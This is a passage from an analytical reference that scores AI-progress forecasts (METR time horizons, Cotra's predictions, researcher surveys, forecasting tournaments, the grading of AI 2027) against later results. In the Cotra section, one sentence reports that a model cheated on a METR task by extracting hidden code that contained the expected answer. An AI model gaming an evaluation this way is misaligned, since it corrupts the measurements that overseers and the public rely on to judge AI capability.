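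The first four columns of numbers below show his results. The last two show when simple extrapolation from a recent estimate would reach the same task lengths. That estimate, from Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR. The faster pace uses the doubling time of 3.6 months given by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on METR's update. The slower pace uses METR's old long-run rate.

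| Task length | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Curves that reach it by 2050 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Late 2028 | 2032 | 2039 | 94% | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year | Mid-2029 | 2034 | 2041 | 88% | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten years | Early 2029 | 2037 | 2045 | 54% | July 2029 | March 2032 |

The 10th percentile for ten-year tasks is an earlier date than the one for one-year tasks only because each row leaves out the curves that never reach its task length.

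Even at the slower pace, AI would reach one-month tasks before the 10th percentile of dynomight's forecast. He gave an arrival that early about a 9% chance, so his penalty under logarithmic scoring would be about 3.4 bits.

The starting horizon could be wrong, but correcting it would not make his median accurate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A starting horizon 2.3 times shorter would delay the dates in the last column by about eight months, which would move the date for one-month tasks to late 2028.

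Data from inside AI companies show a much larger discrepancy. Naam calculates that his estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 177 times Google's, which puts their 80% horizons at only about 12 and 9 minutes. Starting from 12 minutes and doubling every seven months, AI would reach one-month tasks in spring 2032, which happens to match dynomight's median. But dynomight drew his curves on METR's chart, so the forecast should be judged by METR's measure. The companies' figures are more relevant to whether a one-month horizon on that chart would mean what people expect.

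dynomight's forecast was late partly because he expected the trend to slow down. In August 2025 the best 80% horizon was 25 minutes, for GPT-5, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. A month of work is 400 times as long, or 8.6 doublings. At seven months each, that gives August 2030, and at four months each, June 2028. dynomight thought that the recent acceleration might continue but also that companies might stop spending ever-larger sums on training. On balance, his curves gave a later date than either version of the trend.

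### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, six years after her biological anchors report, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes. She explains that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and that she raised this to 24 because the recent pace might be faster.

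Her adjustment was smaller than it looks. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows over the year to

*4.8 hours × 2*<sup>*12/d*</sup>

A doubling time *d* of four months, close to the pace since 2024, gives 39 hours. Her median of 24 hours corresponds to a doubling every 5.2 months. In effect, she gave only about a one-in-five chance to growth faster than the recent pace.

She had reason to be careful, because her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, though much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. METR's staff were also cautious, and in an informal poll about ten of them gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026.

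In February METR estimated a time horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the number literally, because METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, but the model had solved 14 of those at least some of the time. By 5 March she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

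Cotra also wondered whether horizons that long would still be meaningful. Unlike fixing one small bug, a month-long project can usefully be divided among several people. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

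It is still unclear how wrong her January forecast was. Faisal estimates that the newest models have a time horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. If it is an 80% horizon, the 50% horizon would be several times longer (for GPT-5 it was more than five times longer), and her March guess would look much more accurate.

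Measurement problems could prevent a clear answer. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR has since added longer tasks, but a forecast about one set of tasks does not necessarily apply to another.

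Cotra's other predictions don't depend on time horizons. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. In August she reviewed all ten predictions on Planned Obsolescence.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | By 13 August | Harder task (20%) | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
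| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that beats or equals an admired one | Not done |
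| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The last item was ambiguous because agents had found publishable results, but several readers doubted that the agents could explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra thought AI had met the prediction in spirit. She had given it only a 20% chance, so counting it as met lowers her score, which makes her judgement easier to trust. However, she relied on two AI models for much of the grading, and their grades sometimes differed.

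She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table supports this only modestly. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of the year. If successes were equally likely in every month, about three should have come by mid-August, and three or four did. AI would be about 30% ahead of schedule if the count is four, and on schedule if it is three. Much of the lead came from mathematics. Video and logistics were roughly where she expected, so her probabilities may still prove well calibrated.

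### Where the errors came from

Three of these forecasts were wrong in large part because they gave too little weight to recent trends. Lunt rejected extrapolation outright. A reader pointed out that the doubling time of METR's horizons had fallen from 7 months to 5.7 and then to 4.2, and asked for an argument strong enough to outweigh that trend. Lunt answered that the benchmarks measured only shallow thinking. dynomight used the trend but allowed for a slowdown. Cotra followed it most closely of the three, but her median was nearer to the six-year average than to the pace of the previous two years. Kokotajlo, who says he used simple extrapolation, did best.

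Following the trend still requires judgement, because someone has to decide where it starts. In January 2026, extrapolating from the record since 2019 gave less than 20 hours by the end of the year, while starting from 2024 gave about 39. Neither choice was obviously wrong. The *Think Fast* forecast used data up to April 2026 and was still overtaken within months.

Intuition about the systems themselves was least accurate about how quickly they would change. Lunt knew from experience what the models of 2025 did badly, and some of those weaknesses have lasted, but he could not tell from that experience which weaknesses developers would fix by 2026. His case fits Kahneman and Klein's warning that skill at one task often doesn't carry over to a related one.

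These results don't prove that forecasters should always trust the latest trend. All four forecasts cover a period in which AI progress sped up, so the same large piece of luck affected them all. If progress had stalled in 2025, Lunt would look like the best of the four forecasters, and anyone who had relied on the recent trend would look naive.

Selection bias is another problem, especially for the oldest forecast, Kokotajlo's 2021 story. People still discuss it because so much of it came true, and nobody has counted the forgotten stories from that year. If 100 people had each written a story with an independent 3% chance of matching events this well, the chance of at least one success would be 95%. *AI 2027* will be a fairer test of Kokotajlo's skill, because many people were already paying attention when it came out.

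The four forecasters also answered different questions over different periods, and nobody ran an explicit model on the same questions. Their results can suggest mistakes to avoid, but they can't show whether judgement beats a model.

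## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Individual forecasters usually choose their own questions, so their accuracy is hard to compare. Surveys and tournaments put the same questions to many people. Enough of those questions have now resolved to show that most groups, including people selected for their forecasting skill, underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and the exceptions help to explain why.

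### The AI Impacts surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It emails people who have recently published at leading AI venues. It used two venues for the first two surveys and six for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 18,459 working addresses and a 15% response rate. The response rates for the earlier surveys come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The last two columns show when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

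| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as covering the pace of progress and the possible consequences of advanced AI.

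About five in six researchers contacted in 2023 did not answer, and those who did may not be typical. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. If so, researchers as a whole would have given later dates than the respondents did. Who answers matters, since respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the rest did.

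Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' expected date for machines that are better than people at every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. But for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. It seems that ChatGPT changed researchers' general impression of AI much more than their view of what it would do next.

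### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, using one of two question formats. Half of the respondents are given the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the years. The other half are given three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supply the probabilities. If respondents had a settled forecast in mind, both formats would produce the same one.

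Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave different dates for the same milestone depending on whether they had to name a year or a probability. Adamczewski lists the raw answers about when machines will be better than people at every task. Asked for the year by which the chance would be 50%, the median respondent chose a date 20 years away, in 2043. Asked for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years, the median respondent gave only 30% for 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, in 2063. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports combined forecasts of 17 years and 34 years for the two versions.

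This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was still real, since even the version that produced later dates in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined 2022 forecast. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years in 2023 and 77 years in 2016, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, respondents asked about occupations had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case just beforehand may well have pushed their dates later. The jobs they named most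 often were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced very quickly.

A headline date therefore depends on what the analyst leaves out. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave a date of 2059 (later corrected to 2060) and wrote that it was "biasedly not including" the answers about occupations. Adamczewski combined both sets of answers from 2023 and took the median respondent instead of averaging everyone's probabilities, which gave 2073 instead of the widely quoted 2047. He was unsure that the median was the better choice, but more confident that readers should see how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%.

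Some of the surveys' questions are much less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four differently worded questions about outcomes such as human extinction produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. Researchers may have thought harder about extinction than about dates, or they may simply use 5% to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about".

### Milestones that arrived early

The surveys also asked about narrower achievements, some of which AI has reached. Alexander graded 32 of them in 2023, and the 2016 respondents looked excellent. Six milestones had come before their median date and six after it. Only one result fell outside their 90% range, because AI had still not beaten the best human players of Angry Birds.

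The 2022 respondents answered the same questions and did far worse. Nine milestones came early and none came late. This is partly because the forecasts were graded less than a year after the survey, when a milestone expected in 2027 could have come early but could not yet have come late. But the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, and at most three such surprises would be expected among 32 milestones.

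AI had already reached several of the nine milestones. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. They may have assumed that they had misunderstood the question, since few people expect a survey to ask them to predict something that has already happened. That would not explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met all five.

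Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a length of time that sounded reasonable, such as five years for a problem that seemed hard but not hopeless. People who did this would give a date six years later if surveyed six years later, while people with a real forecast would keep the same date until new evidence arrived. The actual answers fell in between, with the median milestone slipping by three years from 2016 to 2022. If he is right, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were right partly by luck, because the length of time that sounded reasonable happened to be about correct.

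The forecasts for mathematics look similar. In 2023, the combined forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median answer in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, or 30 years away. The expected date was therefore about four years later, although AI had become better at mathematics over the year. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years.

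If the solution holds up, the median was 28 years too late. A median alone can't be scored, though, because a researcher with a median of 2054 might have given 2026 a 10% chance or practically none. Other forecasters gave probabilities that can be scored. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had given 7% for a solution by December 2027. A larger panel, described below, gave a median of 10% for 2027 if substantial help from AI also counted. If the solution is confirmed, their logarithmic penalties would be 3.8 and 3.3 bits, which are poor scores.

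### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers know their subject but have seldom practised forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked for four months, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for good written arguments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since resolved.

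Four of the resolved questions were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
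| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Yet over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, so the superforecasters must have done better on other questions, apparently including some on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

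In both areas the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed. Or they may just have been enthusiastic about their own field, as the climate experts were, at a time when it happened to do well.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

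As described earlier, accuracy on these short-run questions did not go with any particular view of long-term risk.

The tournament's AI timelines are harder to use. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the median date for an "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. The AI had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. Only nine AI experts answered this question, and only five answered the one about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, so the experts' figures could have moved noticeably if one or two people had changed their minds.

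The superforecasters' answers also contradicted each other. In a follow-up survey, their median chance of a year with economic growth above 15% was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though the chance by the later date cannot be lower. In the same survey, about 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which is almost the same deadline. Despite their strong records on short-range questions, such as those about next year's elections, the superforecasters were apparently as sensitive to wording as the AI researchers on questions about 2070.

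Discussion made the superforecasters agree more, but it did not make their AI forecasts accurate. Over the four months, the spread of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The long-run questions would take decades to resolve, so the Institute scored people on them partly by how well they predicted the forecasts of other skilled participants. That may have given people another reason to move towards the consensus.

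### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute's newer project is a monthly survey that will run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. Only 20 of the industry experts work for one of the five leading AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

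Experts from different professions, including economists and people from industry, gave much the same forecasts about AI. Of 408 pairwise comparisons between professions, covering every question about AI progress, 32 showed statistically significant differences, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Individual experts, however, disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040, but a quarter gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

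In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, using the definition given at the start of this reference. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates are conditional, which summaries often leave out. Panellists first gave the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, for which the median was 80%, and then gave a date on the assumption that this would happen. Without the assumption, the chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches

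*50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%*

That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, or about 2057. The calculation is rough because it treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's forecast.

Actual results have already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 or later. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has published some comparisons of the forecasts with the results.

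| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master it by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | On average, all three groups were well below Todd's 23% for the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May |
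| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when this round of questions opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies 1.2 doublings in just over eight months. That is about one doubling every seven months, METR's old long-run rate. At the faster pace of one every four months, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of six.

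The experts' date for an eight-hour horizon is later than even the slower pace implies. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, which would be complete by the autumn of 2027 at seven months each. The median expert said 2030, the superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or, like the AI Impacts respondents, they may have reasoned differently when asked for a year instead of a number of hours. Ramez Naam's reconstruction from benchmark scores already puts the 80% horizon at well over eight hours.

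The panel was too cautious on some questions, but not all. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little visible effect on economic output or employment by now. They also did reasonably well on the use of AI at work. The typical forecast was 4% of tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's best-known early result came from a reporting error. The Institute had described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, finds cures for cancer and outcompetes every human software engineer. The Institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

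The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the closest to reality. An expert who was sure the panel would split 23% for rapid, 49% for moderate and 28% for slow would have answered 23% for rapid, while giving it no chance of winning the vote. A scenario's expected share equals its probability of winning only if the whole panel will agree in 2030 on which scenario came closest. "Closest" is also a weaker claim than "true", because a panellist could pick the rapid scenario even if AI had not cured any cancer.

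The Institute corrected the report after a reader pointed this out and titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, raised it with them. Nobody can recover the missing probabilities from the answers. The 2026 AGI question also depends on what panellists will agree on, but it asks for the chance that a majority will agree, so its 80% is a real probability.

### Forecasts that were too high

In two other exercises, forecasters did not guess too low on everything, as would be expected if they simply lacked imagination about AI. Metaculus ran a tournament with cash prizes on 111 questions about AI progress, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved. Prieto found no overall bias in the site's combined forecasts, but only because opposite errors cancelled out.

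| Kind of question | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Number of new papers in parts of the field | Too high |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' value | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

Prieto doubts that all of these measure AI progress. The questions about computing power, for example, included the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Still, forecasters who expected computing power and research to grow faster than they did cannot have been generally pessimistic about the field.

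Metaculus's combined forecasts on AI also weren't very accurate. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the whole permitted range scores zero. The average for comparable questions across the site was 2.17. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may have picked harder questions about it. An earlier, smaller series of AI questions, answered by some of the site's best forecasters together with AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 and showed no bias. It had only 11 resolved questions of the same type, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

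The other exercise, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), surveyed 421 people about what would happen in AI in 2025. It collected answers between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, when many commentators thought AI progress was hitting a wall. The median forecast for the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, was 88% by the end of the year, but the best system reached 81%. AI companies' revenue was about twice the median forecast. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were also too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

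The benchmark forecast may have been too high partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model, a large advance at the time, while the survey was open. Respondents who had just seen a jump may have expected another. The Metaculus forecasters had made the opposite mistakes, with forecasts that were too low on benchmarks and, if anything, slightly too high on economic indicators. Always raising expert forecasts of AI a little would therefore have improved some and worsened others.

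### Why forecasting skill may not have carried over

The superforecasters had beaten almost everyone else at forecasting world politics, yet they did poorly on AI in 2022. One possible explanation is that they relied on base rates, meaning how often things of a given kind have happened before. This works well in politics, since most governments survive the year and most borders stay where they are. The 2022 results fit this explanation closely. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, and did better on climate technology, where little changed. Hadshar also records the tournament teams' arguments about AGI. Some forecasters argued that pointing to impressive recent progress gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer view.

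However, a long view does not have to mean forecasting slow progress, because the forecast depends on which past trend is used as the base rate. AI benchmarks had been rising for years, and a forecaster could have used that rise. Todd gives a similar explanation for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts were about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The panel's seven-month doublings in 2026 look like a stronger version of the same caution. But the experts on that panel made almost exactly the same forecast as the superforecasters, so this caution isn't limited to people trained on politics.

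Another possible explanation is that the forecasters were unfamiliar with benchmarks. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, and someone who has seen few of them may extend the curve in a straight line. If the odds that an AI solves a problem quadruple every six months, a score of 2% rises to about 8% after six months, 25% after a year and 57% after eighteen months.

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
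|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% | 95% |
| Straight line through the first two scores | 2% | 8% | 13% | 19% | 24% | 30% |

After 30 months the straight-line forecast is off by 65 points, although the underlying progress has continued as before. Todd says he made roughly this mistake when he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step rather than a doubling. The same mistake would also explain why AI experts, who had seen more benchmarks introduced and retired, did better in 2022.

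This explanation doesn't fit the other results well. Everyone is familiar with revenue in dollars, yet the superforecasters of 2025–26 and the respondents to the 2025 survey both underestimated it. Forecasting whether AI will win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad requires no knowledge of how benchmark scores behave, but the superforecasters gave the actual outcome a lower probability on that question than on any other AI question. In the 2025 survey, forecasts were too high for an AI benchmark and too low for revenue, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity with benchmarks were the problem. Inexperience with benchmarks probably made some forecasts worse, but it can't be the main cause.

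The last possibility is that there is much less to explain than there seems to be. All four AI results in the 2022 tournament depended on the rapid improvement of language models after the forecasts closed. Multiplying the ratios in the tournament table gives 65, so a reader who treated the four questions as independent would now trust the AI experts' forecasts 65 times as much as the superforecasters'. If all four results reflected a single surprise, a fairer figure is the typical ratio for one question, about 2.8. If the correlation between the questions were 0.5, the four would count as 1.6 independent questions under the formula used earlier.

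A single surprise could therefore explain most of the superforecasters' deficit against the experts, but not the general tendency to underestimate AI, which has appeared in separate periods. The Metaculus benchmark forecasts mostly resolved before or just after ChatGPT's release. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to anticipate what language models did next. The panellists of 2025 and 2026 had seen all of that, and their forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue were still too low. A forecaster can reasonably expect a return to normal after one surprise, but that expectation is harder to defend after three.

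There is also some evidence that the superforecasters learned from it. In 2022 their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. In 2026 their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', and their date for eight-hour tasks was two years earlier. The definitions and the experts changed in between, so only the order of the groups is comparable. Among panellists who rated AI's likely importance in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters also raised their ratings about twice as much as the experts did. Todd still ranks superforecasters below the experts over the past 18 months, but many of the forecasts used in that ranking are from 2025, before this change.

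Tetlock's study of political experts found that the better forecasters changed their minds more readily when events surprised them. The superforecasters seem to have done the same on AI, even though their starting estimates were poor. A tournament that scores a single forecast years later, as the 2022 one did, does not measure this skill. The monthly panel can measure it if the same questions recur often enough to show who revised their forecasts first and in the right direction.

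## Scorecards that compare forecasts with events

A tournament question can be scored as soon as it resolves. A scenario such as *AI 2027* is harder to score because it describes a single path through events and attaches almost no probabilities to them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) grades the scenario by pace, which is how fast the real world is moving along that path. In this method, forecasters write down a detailed path, wait, and check whether events are following it at all. If so, they estimate the speed and lengthen or shorten the rest of the timeline to match.

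A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. A simple way to calculate it is

*pace = months the scenario takes to reach today's level ÷ months that have passed*

The scenario started in April 2025 with a best score of 72% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing real software bugs, and predicted 85% by mid-2025. Eli Lifland later clarified that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, five months after the start. The best score by then was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points compared with the predicted 13. If the scenario's score rises in a straight line, it reaches 74.5% in just under one month. Five months had passed, so progress was 0.19 times the predicted pace.

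Other people graded the same prediction and got much better results for the scenario.

| Score at the start | Score reached | Date | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 74.5% | End of August 2025 | 0.19 |
| 65% | 74.5% | End of August 2025 | 0.48 |
| 72% | 81% | End of December 2025 | 0.38 |
| 70%, using many attempts at once | 82%, using many attempts at once | End of September 2025 | 0.67 |

The 65% comes from *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), which used the benchmark's public leaderboard and concluded in July that progress was about half as fast as the scenario predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) used the 82% and concluded in October that the predictions were late by weeks, not months. But the 82% came from a model that made many attempts in parallel and kept the best. A commenter pointed out that a model run this way had already scored 70% in the spring, so the score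 had risen by two points a month instead of the predicted three.

The scenario's other early benchmark prediction did better. It was that AI would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, by the end of August, and an AI agent scored 70% on 3 October. However, that score was on a corrected version of the test, on which some models score higher than on the original and others score lower.

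### From 65% in February to 70–90% in August

For the February grade, the AI Futures Project sorted 15 numerical predictions into categories and combined the results for each category. This gave a pace of 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, which the authors summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figure because they are more certain about how much computing power companies will have than about what companies will achieve with it.

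This choice affects the projected dates. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 84% of the scenario's pace, that would take 25 months, until May 2027, and at 58% it would take 36 months, until April 2028. At 65%, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly later.

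The scenario was faster than most of its authors' medians, so a pace below 1 doesn't show that they were too optimistic. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario put it in March 2027. If progress were steady, his median would imply a pace of about 0.37. By that standard, the pace of 0.65 was faster than he expected.

The worst result was for AI's speed-up of AI research, which scored 17%. Nobody can observe this quantity directly, and the authors had lowered their estimate of where it stood in April 2025. Such a revision can greatly reduce the score. In a hypothetical example, a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.2x to 1.4x, but better evidence later shows that it rose from 1.05x to 1.23x. The rise was 90% as large as predicted, but measured from the scenario's starting point, the speed-up moved only from 1.2x to 1.23x, or 15% of the predicted rise.

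OpenAI's revenue had reached about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation was well behind, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 instead of in June, as in the scenario.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Progress had sped up, but they had also changed what they graded. They removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It makes sense to drop predictions whose dates have passed, because a shortfall in August 2025 is weak evidence of the pace a year later. But because the two grades cover different predictions, the rise between them doesn't measure acceleration.

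The ranking of the measures had also changed by November. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A similar measure had done worst in February. If METR is right, the scenario's February average of 65%, which that measure had lowered, was a poor guide to the next nine months.

### Two answers for time horizons

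According to the February grading, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error that made the curve steeper than the one the model implied.

The 1.04 figure is the better test of the model, but 0.66 is the better test of what the group told readers, who in 2025 could see only the published graph. Lifland accepted in an online discussion that it was reasonable to judge the group by its graph. A forecaster who may use either curve after seeing the data can always pick the one that fits better.

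The same problem will come up at the end of this month. In the old model's central run, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In a run of the newer AI Futures Model, set by hand to match the scenario's speed, it reaches about a year. Ramez Naam estimated the horizon at 26.7 hours in September, and at the recent rate it would grow to about 58 hours by the end of the year. That would be 7.9 doublings from the 15 minutes of April 2025, compared with 8.9 on the first curve and 13 on the second. Measured in doublings, progress would therefore be at about 88% of the "AI 2027 pace" on the first curve and 61% on the second.

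### Counting predictions instead

An independent tracker of the scenario, run from Hamburg by somebody with no connection to its authors, splits it into 53 predictions and gives each a status. AI agents gather the evidence, and the tracker's owner approves every change. This was the count in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
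| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

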